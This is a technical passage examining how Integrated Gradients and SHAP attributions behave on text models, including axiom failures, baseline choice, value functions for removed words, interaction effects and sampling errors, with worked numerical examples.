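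The uniform method reduced the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference in output. With BERT on IMDB, Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a median error of 110 per cent for the discretized method and 15 per cent for the uniform one. But across all their experiments, the uniform method's median error ranged from 15 to 31 per cent, well above the 5 per cent that Sundararajan and colleagues treated as acceptable for the straight path.

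Enguehard recommends the mask token as the baseline for any model that has one, as do Sinha Roy and Kundu. GPT-style models have no mask token, so Enguehard uses padding instead, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or the zero vector.

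## Which axioms Integrated Gradients satisfies when the input is text

The axioms describe an exact integral over a function of real numbers. To produce a heat-map of a film review, software approximates this integral, reduces hundreds of scores per token to one, and often rescales the result. The function that Integrated Gradients differentiates also accepts any vector, although the model only ever receives tokens. Only some of the axioms still hold under these conditions. Even for the exact integral, the claim that the axioms uniquely identify Integrated Gradients had to be corrected.

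### Conditions on the exact integral

Completeness follows from a theorem of calculus that adding up the gradient along any path gives the total change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the model's output is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its gradients add up to 0 even though the output changes by 1.

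Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two stronger conditions. The function must be Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and it must be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. Ordinary network layers meet the first condition on any bounded range of inputs. The second fails for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The two features are equal at every point of the straight path, and the function is not differentiable where they are equal, so the scores do not exist.

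Near the crease, the scores are defined but change abruptly. Integrated Gradients gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ at (1, 0.99), but 0 and 1 at (0.99, 1). None of the six axioms requires similar inputs to get similar scores. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that with ReLU and max functions there can be no limit on how fast the scores change with the input, but that there is a limit if the model's gradient changes at a limited rate. BERT uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, so undefined scores are not much of a practical worry there.

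### The uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients in two steps, both of which turned out to be wrong as stated. They claimed first that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and second that the straight path is the only one that preserves symmetry.

The first step uses a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. The theorem assumes that the cost never falls when a participant demands more and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for language models, because adding "not" can lower the output, and the word may then need a negative score. Lundstrom and colleagues show that without these assumptions, the axioms also allow paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem rules out.

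For the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), a path could run once round the edges of the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then go through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This path gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but $x_1$ gets a negative score even though raising it within the square never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature gets a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom allows only averages over paths that never double back. The Shapley value with a baseline is one such average. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original axioms allow any method that isn't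 an average over paths.

The flaw in the second step is that symmetry applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas construct a rule that follows the straight path in those cases and bends elsewhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a simpler one:

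$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

If two features change by the same total amount between the baseline and the input, they change equally at every point along the path, so symmetry holds. If the amounts differ, the path curves. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 2) with baseline (0, 0), the path is $(t, 2t^4)$ and the scores are 0.4 and 1.6, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also found a bent path that satisfies a stronger symmetry axiom, which compares an input with its swapped version.

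Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line, which is still the simplest path that works. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes a curved path, still cites the 2017 theorem as having shown that only the straight path preserves symmetry for every function.

Even if the theorem were sound, the symmetry axiom would rarely constrain attributions for text. Two embedding dimensions rarely have equal values in both the input and the baseline. The two copies of "very" in "very very good" have equal embeddings, but a model that uses word order does not treat their positions as interchangeable.

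### Repaired characterisations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several theorems that replace the 2017 claim. Each shows that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a given class that satisfies all of a given set of axioms.

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never double back | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
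| All methods that use a baseline | completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity if the model contains ReLU) |
| All methods that use a baseline, on very smooth (analytic) functions | a rule for products of powers, continuity |

Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the scores, provided the baseline is converted too. This axiom requires the path to have the same shape for every input, which excludes the bent paths above. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality, which Sundararajan and Najmi had already used, seems more sensible for investors splitting a return than for a machine-learning model. It is hard to think of a language model to which proportionality would apply, since the output would have to depend only on the sum of the embedding numbers.

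Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one function is everywhere at least as sensitive to one feature as a second function is to another, the first feature's score per unit of change is at least as large as the second's. The axiom also requires a score of zero for any feature that equals its baseline value. A reader who considers this a flaw in Integrated Gradients therefore has no reason to accept the axiom.

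Under the rule for products of powers, each feature's share is proportional to its exponent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $x_1^{100}x_2$, with both features equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns $x_1$ 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value assigns it half. They consider the Integrated Gradients split fair and the Shapley split naive. They also doubt that any single method is best, since no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

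Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses Integrated Gradients to measure how strongly features in one hidden layer of a network affect features in the next. Apollo Research's *Interpretability* uses a different axiom to argue that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies its requirements. Under this axiom, if the axes are rotated until the vector of activations (the numbers in the hidden layer) lies along the first axis, the first coordinate should get the whole score. The proof relies on Friedman's theorem in the same way as the 2017 paper, so it also needs something like non-decreasing positivity.

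### Functions of text and functions of embeddings

Implementation invariance requires that two models get the same scores if their outputs are equal for all inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by noting that training can arrive at different weights for the same function, depending on how it starts, and that this should not change the scores. For Integrated Gradients on text, the inputs include every vector in the embedding space, and almost none of those vectors represents a token. Two models that give the same outputs for all real text can therefore still get different scores.

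Suppose each of two words has an embedding of a single number, 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. One model computes $x_1x_2$ and another computes $x_1^2x_2$. Both output 1 if the two words are present and 0 otherwise, so no text can tell them apart. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path is $(\alpha, \alpha)$. For the first model, the gradient for each word is $\alpha$, and the scores are

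$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12.$$

For the second, the gradients are $2x_1x_2 = 2\alpha^2$ and $x_1^2 = \alpha^2$, and the scores are

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac23 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac13.$$

Implementation invariance does not apply to this pair, because the two functions differ at inputs such as (½, 1). The gap can also be much larger. Adding $6x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ to $x_1x_2$ does not change the output when each input is 0 or 1, but it changes the Integrated Gradients scores to −½ and 1½. Other multiples of the same term can produce any two scores that add up to 1. The Shapley value with a zero baseline gives ½ and ½ in every case, because it uses only the four combinations of present and absent words.

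Trained models probably behave less erratically between word embeddings than the models in this example, and two real models never agree on every possible text. The example still shows that the scores can depend on how a model responds to inputs that don't correspond to any text. Knowing that one model squares $x_1$ and the other doesn't may be useful for studying a model's internal computation, but it doesn't help explain how the output depends on the words, and no experiment with text could confirm it.

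*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* lists implementation invariance among the properties of its method, which uses a nonlinear path. But the method picks that path by looking up neighbouring words, so adding a word to the vocabulary could change the scores of a sentence that does not contain it.

### A shift that the model cancels

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that differ only in the zero point of their inputs and the first-layer biases that compensate for it. The first network classifies handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The second has the same weights but receives the images with every pixel lowered by 1. To cancel this shift, the bias of each first-layer neuron changes from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$, where $m$ is the vector added to every input and $w$ is the neuron's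 weight vector. Both networks give the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images.

With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients produced different heat-maps for the two networks. With a baseline made of the lowest pixel value in the data, the heat-maps were identical, because that baseline shifted with the images. Kindermans and colleagues then added a pattern of checkered boxes to the images instead of a constant. Neither baseline compensated for this, and the pattern appeared in the heat-map of a digit.

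The experiments used images, but the same algebra applies to text. BERT adds a position embedding to each token's embedding. Adding a vector $m$ to every token embedding in the vocabulary and subtracting $m$ from every position embedding would leave the sums unchanged, and therefore the output for any text. But a zero token embedding would now produce the sum that $-m$ produced before.

Suppose a film-review classifier's logit is the sum of one-number embeddings, 2 for "superb" and −1 for "thin", plus a bias of 0. With a zero baseline, the scores are 2 and −1. If every embedding rises by 1 and the bias falls by 2, the logit for the two words is still 1, but the scores become 3 and 0, so "thin" no longer counts against the film. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness because each sums to the logit minus the output at the baseline, which has fallen from 0 to −2. Checking the sum therefore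 wouldn't reveal the change, but checking the output at the baseline would.

A baseline built from a mask token, a padding token or the average embedding moves with the rest of the vocabulary, so it gives the same scores before and after the shift. This supports using such baselines without relying on a deletion test. The argument is weaker for models that neither add position embeddings nor have a bias near the input, because they can't cancel a shift as simply.

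### Scores that do not add up

Completeness can fail in practice for several reasons, and comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the output detects only some of them.

The most common error is using too few steps to approximate the integral. Completeness helps detect this error, because the attributions should sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and for the baseline. For BERT on single-sentence reviews, Enguehard measured a gap between the sum and the difference of 0.304 with 50 steps and 0.055 with 250. The extra steps raised comprehensiveness, measured by deleting tokens, only from 0.345 to 0.352.

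A correct sum does not guarantee correct scores, because errors can cancel. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the exact scores are 1 and −1. The standard approximation with five steps gives 1.2 and −1.2, which add up to the correct total of 0 even though each score is wrong by 20 per cent.

Completeness also fails when software combines a token's scores across embedding dimensions by taking their norm instead of their sum. A token with scores of 3 and −3 on two dimensions has a sum of 0 and a norm of 4.24, while a token with scores of 1 and 1 has a sum of 2 and a norm of 1.41, so the two methods rank the tokens in opposite orders. A completeness check passes if it is run on the separate dimensions before the norms are taken, so it has to be run on the final scores that the reader will see.

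The norm also depends on the choice of axes. If the token differs from the baseline by (3, 3) and the average gradient is (1, −1), the scores are 3 and −3. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and adjusting the model to match changes the difference to (4.24, 0) and the gradient to (0, −1.41), so both scores and the norm become 0. The sum is 0 either way, because a dot product does not depend on the axes. Embedding dimensions seldom have meaning of their own, so this favours the signed sum, even though it loses information when large scores cancel.

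Adding steps does not close the gap for Sequential Integrated Gradients, because its separate baselines break completeness for the sentence as a whole. Enguehard measured a gap of 4.93 with 10 steps and 4.82 with 50. The check detects this gap in the raw scores, but the final division can hide it. If software divided the raw scores of 4 and 2 for "not bad" by their sum, it would show 0.67 and 0.33. These add up to 1, which equals the change in the logit, so the check would pass only because of the division.

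Using separate baselines also makes the method violate symmetry between single dimensions. Let the output be $a_1a_2b_1$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ belong to one word and $b_1$ to another, with all values 1 and all baselines 0. Swapping $a_1$ and $b_1$ never changes the output, but the sequential method gives ½ to $a_1$ and 1 to $b_1$. Ordinary Integrated Gradients gives each dimension ⅓. Enguehard's own counterexample, a model that treats two words interchangeably, does not quite work, because if the words are identical, masking either one has the same effect and their scores match.

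### Whether completeness is worth having

Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness as a sign that the method has accounted for everything, especially when the model's output is used as a number. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from a person's credit record. A customer would have little use for a breakdown that did not add up to the premium.

In the comments on Apollo Research's post, one reader, who stressed that they were not very confident, saw no need for completeness and doubted that any sensible method could have it. The reader had the same doubt about attribution in general, including credit for decisions, and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. Someone replied, also tentatively, that scores need some kind of normalisation because unbounded numbers hardly seem to divide up an output, and noted that the post's title calls the method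 only "decent".

Apollo Research's practice gives the completeness axiom limited support. It summarises scores over a dataset by taking their root mean square, which breaks completeness. It reports that the result seems workable, and that it found no case where an obviously important feature scored zero, given a good choice of axes.

The same commenter asked why anyone would prefer Integrated Gradients to ablation, which sets one feature to its baseline value and measures the change. For a single pair of features, ablation is faster. For all pairs between two layers of $d$ features, ablation takes about $d^2$ runs of the model, while Integrated Gradients takes about $d$ times the number of steps. Integrated Gradients has this advantage because there are many outputs to explain. A heat-map explains one output, and masking each of 25 words in turn takes 26 runs, fewer than the 50 steps that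 Enguehard used.

The disagreement matters only when words interact. If a model adds up the contributions of its words, each word's score can equal the effect of deleting it, and the scores can also add up to the total. In "not bad", the effects of deleting each word on its own add up to 6, but the two words together raise the logit by only 1, so any complete method must give at least one of them a score that differs from the effect of deleting it. The breakdown of a premium has to match the total because the total is a sum of money, but few readers need the logit for a review classified as positive divided up exactly. With a zero baseline, the total for the review is also a difference from the model's output for an input that is not text.

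## What SHAP assumes when the features are words

A user can compute Shapley values by running the model on real tokens, which avoids the vectors between words that cause trouble for Integrated Gradients. The difficulty is deciding which tokens should replace the absent words. This decision is part of the value function. Olsen and Christensen (2026) point out in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* that someone has to specify this function before Shapley values can explain a model.

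### Two value functions for "not good"

Suppose a classifier gives the review "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive. Two users compute Shapley values for this prediction but represent absent words differently, so some of the outputs differ.

| Words present | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under Rule A, "good" raises the probability by 0.4 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.3 if it is added after "not", so its score is +0.05. The score for "not" is the average of −0.1 and −0.8, which is −0.45. Under Rule B, "good" raises the probability by 0.2 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.4 if it is added second, so its score is −0.10, and the score for "not" is −0.50. Both users have calculated correctly and both sets of scores satisfy completeness, but "good" counts slightly in favour of the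 review on the Rule A heat-map and slightly against it on the Rule B heat-map.

In a text of $n$ words, raising the output with no words present by some amount lowers every word's score by $1/n$ of that amount. Here that output rises by 0.2, so both scores fall by 0.1. The ranking of the words stays the same, but a score near zero can change sign. Raising the output for "not" alone from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the score for "not" by 0.05 and lowers the other word's score by 0.05.

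### Four ways to remove a word

*InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews three common ways to remove a feature: replace it with a fixed reference value, with values drawn at random from the data, or with values that fit the features still present. Each produces a different Shapley value. A fourth option for text is to delete the word and close the gap.

Deleting words requires no substitute for them, but it shortens the text and shifts the later words to new positions. It can also change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that read table rows as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Deleting the token "5" leaves "Age: 0", and the model may then respond to the wrong age. *TabSHAP* avoids this by removing the whole entry, but ordinary prose has no such obvious units to remove. The value function also requires the model's output when every word is deleted, and a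 classifier may never have been trained on an empty text.

Replacing each removed word with a mask token preserves the text's length and word positions, but heavily masked texts are still off-distribution. The Shapley formula gives equal total weight to every possible number of words already present, so on average about half the text is masked, far more than in BERT's training. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns more generally that fixed replacements can create unrealistic inputs and misleading scores.

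Random replacement swaps the removed words for words from other texts and averages the model's outputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) uses the review "most new movies have a bright sheen" as an example. The method keeps the first four words and takes the last three from "a technical triumph and an extraordinary bore", which gives "most new movies have an extraordinary bore". This result is readable, but the procedure doesn't ensure that the borrowed words fit the words it keeps.

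Random replacement can also take all the missing words from one other text, or each word from a different text. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice matters, using the model $x_1x_2$ and data in which both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. The average output is 1/2 if the two values are drawn together and 1/4 if they are drawn separately. For the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, the scores therefore add up to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

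Conditional replacement uses a language model to fill the gaps with words that suit the remaining ones. This method is the closest to Lundberg and Lee's 2017 definition, and Olsen and Christensen describe it as standard. It should produce the most natural texts, though the results depend on the language model. For the same four words, Lu reports that a BERT model given extra training on the study's datasets produced "most new movies have gone the back".

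Sundararajan and Najmi prove that random and conditional replacement give the same scores if the features are statistically independent. Words in a sentence are far from independent, so a user has to choose whether replacements should depend on the context.

### Credit for a word that the model ignores

The dependence on context can give credit to words that have no effect on the model's output. Suppose a classifier's logit is 2 when "Kong" is present and 0 otherwise, and the text contains "Hong Kong". With masks, "Hong" never changes the output, so its score is 0 and the score for "Kong" is 2. With conditional replacement, a good language model that receives only "Hong" will nearly always fill in "Kong". The average output is then about 2 when at least one of the words is present. When neither is present, it is about 0 because few texts mention Hong Kong, so each word gets a score of about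 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi give a numerical version. Their model computes $y^2$ and does not use $x$. The data consist almost entirely of the points (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, plus a very rare point (5, 5), which is the input to be explained. The average output is close to 2.5, and the output at (5, 5) is 25. Only (5, 5) has $x = 5$, so fixing $x$ at 5 raises the conditional average to 25, and fixing $y$ at 5 does the same. The two features therefore split the difference of 22.5 equally, and the unused feature $x$ gets 11.25.

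The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 patients to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model used only three of the features. Conditional Shapley values gave non-zero scores to the other seven, while Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave them zero. An auditor checking whether a model ignored a patient's sex could wrongly conclude from the conditional scores that it did not.

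Shapley's theorem applies the dummy axiom to the value function, so these results do not contradict the axiom. Under conditional replacement, $x$ can change the value function without changing the model's output, so the axiom holds for the value function but fails for the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that linearity fails, but their example counts as players only the features that each part of the model uses. The scores do add up when both features are players throughout.

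Correlated features can also get scores with a misleading sign. In another example from the same paper, the model is $100x + y$ and the data contain the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. At (1, 0) the output is 100 and the score for $y$ is about +16. At (1, 1) the output is 101 and the score for $y$ is about −8. Raising $y$ raises the output, but its score becomes negative because $x = 0$ in half of the data points where $y = 1$. Similarly, a harmless word that usually appears in bad reviews could get a negative score.

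Giving "Hong" half the credit is reasonable for users who want to know how much a reader could infer about the output from seeing only that word. But people usually read a heat-map as showing which words the model uses, and the score is a poor guide to that.

Conditional averages are also hard to estimate from data. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if no other example shares any feature value with the input, whichever feature comes first determines the output, so all features get equal scores regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would be enough to cause this. Averaging over similar values instead of identical ones reduced the problem, but the scores changed with the definition of "similar". Text has the same problem because a few words in fixed positions will often match only one training sentence. A language model can fill in the missing words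 without an exact match, but its errors then affect the scores.

### Replacement words that carry sentiment

Lu uses the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labels as negative, to examine a different problem. Lu collected possible rankings of the five words from language-processing researchers and used deletion tests to choose the most faithful one for comparison. That ranking, from most to least supportive of "negative", was "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". Shapley values with random and with conditional replacement both identified "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but they often misplaced "plot" and "but".

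Lu traces the errors to the replacement words. To find what "plot" adds to "is fun but", the method compares texts containing "plot" with texts containing a substitute. With a conditional filling, the classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a probability of 0.03 of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a probability of 0.51. Although "plot" ranks second among the words that support the "negative" label, replacing "practice" with "plot" lowers the probability of that label by 0.48, a change that depends as much on "practice" as on "plot".

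Lu argues that a good replacement should give no information about the class. In symbols, if $x'_i$ is the replacement for word $i$ and $y$ is the class, then $p(y \mid x'_i) = p(y)$. Searching for such a word in every case would be slow, so Lu keeps the sampled replacements and weights them by $\hat H(x'_i)$, a normalised entropy. It is 0 if the replacement word settles the class by itself and 1 if it leaves all classes equally likely. Each sample then contributes

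$$f_y(\text{text with word } i) - \hat H(x'_i)\, f_y(\text{text with } x'_i),$$

where $f_y$ is the probability of the predicted class.

The weighting improved the results of deletion tests on the older models BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives comprehensiveness for BERT when the test replaced the top 20 per cent of words with padding. It covers SST2 (film reviews), SNIPS (requests sorted by intent) and 20 Newsgroups (forum posts sorted by topic).

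| Replacement | SST2 | SNIPS | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.471 |
| Random, weighted | 0.553 | 0.332 | 0.701 |
| Conditional | 0.352 | 0.232 | 0.530 |
| Conditional, weighted | 0.464 | 0.310 | 0.595 |

Without weighting, random replacement did better than conditional replacement on two of these datasets and worse on the third, so neither is a safe default. Lu did not include a version of SHAP that fills the gaps with padding. That version would match the test more closely and might have done as well as the weighted methods.

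The weighting also has a drawback that the deletion tests do not measure. Because it applies only to the second term, a word can get a nonzero score even when it doesn't change the output. Suppose the output is 0.8 both with the word and with its replacement, and the replacement's weight is 0.5. The sample then contributes 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the word's score. The weighted scores therefore satisfy neither completeness nor the dummy axiom, and they are no longer Shapley values of any single value function. They may rank words better, but their sizes are hard to interpret.

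### One score per word and the loss of interactions

Even with a value function that everyone accepts, a single score per word cannot describe negation. Under Rule A, "not" alone lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, and "good" alone raises it to 0.9. If the two effects added up, "not good" would get 0.8. It gets 0.1, and the difference of −0.7 is the interaction between the words. The Shapley formula gives half of this interaction to each word, so the score for "not" is −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45, and the score for "good" is 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. "Good" looks almost irrelevant because a large positive effect and a large negative one nearly cancel.

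A classifier that doesn't model negation could produce the same heat-map. Suppose it outputs 0.5 for no words, 0.05 for "not", 0.55 for "good" and 0.1 for both. Whether or not the other word is present, "not" lowers the output by 0.45 and "good" raises it by 0.05, so the Shapley values are again −0.45 and 0.05. The two classifiers get identical scores for "not good" even though the first labels a review reading "good" as positive with high confidence and this one is close to undecided.

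An interaction index gives pairs of words scores of their own. The Shapley interaction index for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big].$$

The bracket measures how far the joint effect of the two words differs from the sum of their separate effects, and the formula averages this difference over the other words present. For "not good", the formula gives −0.7 with the first classifier and 0 with the second, so it distinguishes the two classifiers. The result still depends on the value function, since Rule B gives −0.6.

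Showing interactions between pairs of words makes the explanation longer, since twenty words form 190 pairs. Pairs alone also do not fully describe a phrase such as "not very good", in which three words interact. Each word's ordinary Shapley value already includes half of its interaction with every other word, so a display that shows both Shapley values and pair interactions has to subtract those halves from the Shapley values to avoid counting them twice.

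Lu objects that the index is symmetric. The score of −0.7 belongs equally to both words, although a reader would say that "not" reverses "good". Lu defines a directed measure of how much one word's presence raises or lowers the information the other gives about the class. In the review about the plot, it gives different values for the effect of "confusing" on "fun" and of "fun" on "confusing". Lu uses this measure to analyse SHAP's errors and does not test it separately as an explanation for readers.

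### Transformers and additive models

The "not good" classifier is a single example with one interaction, but Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that interactions are unavoidable in transformers, even when the task needs none. In an additive model, each token has a fixed weight, which may depend on its position, and the log-odds (the logit in a two-class model) are the sum of these weights plus a constant.

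The proof uses texts that repeat one word. An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each token, with weights that add up to 1. If the text is "perfect" repeated five times, the layer averages five identical vectors and produces the same result as for a single "perfect". The next layer then also receives identical vectors, so the same holds at every layer and the output cannot depend on the number of copies. An additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5 adds 1.5 for every copy, so no transformer of this kind can match it. The only additive models such a transformer can represent are those whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

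The proof leaves out position embeddings, which real models use and which would in principle let a transformer count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for all possible texts, and they tested this on unmodified models. They generated texts averaging 15 words in length from ten words with known weights, and trained transformers to predict labels drawn from the additive rule. When they fed in "perfect" repeated different numbers of times, the outputs hardly changed, however many layers the transformers had. Simple fully connected networks learned the rule fairly well.

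KernelSHAP should have given each "perfect" a score of 1.5. Its scores were close to that for the fully connected network, but for BERT and GPT-2 they were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. Leemann and colleagues present this as a failure to recover the rule behind the data, but the scores describe the transformers roughly correctly. If the output stays the same as copies of the word are added, completeness requires the copies to share a fixed total, so each gets a lower score as their number grows. The scores do mislead anyone who expects deleting a word to lower the output by that word's score, because deleting one of several copies barely changes the output.

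The proof is a stronger objection to SHAP when SHAP deletes words than when it masks them, because the proof compares texts of different lengths and masking keeps the length fixed. An average over a fixed number of tokens is a sum divided by a constant, so a transformer that attends equally to every token can be additive for texts of one length.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores. Its value $c_i$ is the log-odds that the token would produce on its own, and its importance $s_i$ determines how much weight it gets beside other tokens:

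$$F = \sum_i \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\; c_i .$$

In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so stronger words easily outweighed it. This method, called SLALOM, predicted how the output changed when up to ten random tokens were removed from a text, with up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next best method. The version that achieved this had an advantage because it had been fitted to texts with random tokens removed. On a test that used only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM and SHAP had the same average result, 0.032, across BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The second score therefore seems to help more with predicting the size of an effect than with finding the important words.

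SLALOM cannot represent negation either. Its output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so it lies between the lowest and highest values. In the "not good" example, the words alone give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, and no weighted average of their log-odds corresponds to 0.1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover the meaning of phrases.

### Errors from sampling subsets

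Exact Shapley values for twenty tokens require the model's outputs for 1,048,576 subsets. With random or conditional replacement, each output is an average over many filled-in texts. Olsen and Christensen use tables with few features so that they can evaluate every subset and study the error from the replacements alone. Explanations of sentences usually have this error as well as the error from evaluating only some of the subsets.

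Because KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the subsets, its scores vary from one sample to the next, and they vary more for some words than for others. Sampling random orders of the words is a simpler way to show this. In the "not good" example under Rule A, each order gives "good" either +0.4 or −0.3, with equal probability. The true score is 0.05, but after 100 random orders the standard error is 0.035, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 7 per cent of the time. Sampling is unnecessary for two words, but a word in a long text whose effect varies this much would have the same error. Words affected by negation are likely to vary this much because their effects change direction with the context.

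Lu repeated the calculations five times with 100 samples and found that the results were fairly stable. On SST2, comprehensiveness varied by about 0.008 between runs. But comprehensiveness is averaged over many reviews, so it could stay stable even if the scores in a single review changed considerably.

More samples reduce SHAP's sampling error but take longer, and halving the error takes about four times as many. Leemann and colleagues measured an average of 11.6 seconds per text for SHAP with 5,000 samples, compared with 0.02 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

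Some programs save time by changing the formula. *TabSHAP* averages the value function over the sampled subsets that contain a feature and subtracts the average over those that do not. It always includes the subsets missing just one feature, and it calls the result a proxy for Shapley values. This calculation, applied to all three non-empty subsets of "not good" under Rule A, gives −0.65 for "not" and +0.10 for "good", while the Shapley values are −0.45 and +0.05. Larger samples would not remove this difference, because it comes from how the formula weights the subsets.

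### Errors from grouping neighbouring words

The Partition explainer in the SHAP software library reduces the number of subsets by arranging the words in a tree of groups. According to the SHAP documentation, the number of model runs then grows with the square of the number of features if the tree is balanced. For twenty tokens, this takes hundreds of runs instead of a million. The resulting scores are Owen values. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that an Owen value is an average over orders, like a Shapley value, but includes only the orders in which the members of each group are consecutive.

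The score for "not" in the phrase "not half bad" can double depending on how the tree groups the words. Suppose a classifier's logit is 1 when all three words are present and 0 otherwise. When the words are added one at a time, the last one gets all the credit, so each word's Shapley value is 1/3. If "half" and "bad" form a group, "not" can come before or after them but never between them. It comes last in half of the remaining orders, so its score is 1/2, and the other two get 1/4 each. If "not" and "half" form the group instead, "bad" gets 1/2 and "not" gets 1/4. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) points out that grouping makes no difference if each word forms its own group or if one group contains all the words. SHAP's documentation says the same of linear models.

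For text, the groups usually consist of neighbouring words. This makes sense for "not good", but a negation can be far from the word it affects, as in "I did not, for all the talent involved, find it good". The tree would probably join "not" to "did" and "good" to "it" long before it put "not" and "good" in the same group.

Grouping has an advantage when words depend on each other. According to SHAP's documentation, a group receives the credit it would get as a single feature, so the group's total does not depend on texts that contain only some of its words. In "Hong Kong", the total for the name would not depend on the model's output when "Hong" appears without "Kong", although the division of credit between the two words still would.

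The explainer may also stop before it has divided every group. SHAP's tutorial page *Partition explainer* says that the explainer often leaves credit on whole groups, and that this suits text because a run of neighbouring words is a sensible unit. In the formula *ShapBPT* (2026) gives for this kind of calculation, the members of an undivided group share its credit equally. Under Rule A, "not good" as a whole lowers the probability by 0.4, so each word would get −0.2. The −0.4 is easy to understand as a score for the phrase, but the −0.2 for "good" reflects only the decision to stop dividing.

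### Probability or log-odds

Finally, the choice of output scale for the value function can change the sign of a score, because the log-odds scale stretches differences near 0 and 1. Take Rule A again, but suppose that the classifier gives "not good" a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1. Adding "good" first raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding it second lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.05. These changes are +0.4 and −0.35, so the score for "good" is their average, +0.025. On the log-odds scale, the same changes are +2.20 and −2.54, and the score is −0.17.

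Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often the scores for probability and log-odds have opposite signs. They used a simple model whose log-odds are the sum of two independent, normally distributed features and a constant, and simulated a million cases for each setting. When the two features' contributions had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the signs were opposite in 6.45 per cent of cases with average log-odds of 0, and in 10.71 per cent with an average of 1. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, the share was at most 0.23 per cent, because the curve that relates log-odds to probability is almost straight over such a short range.

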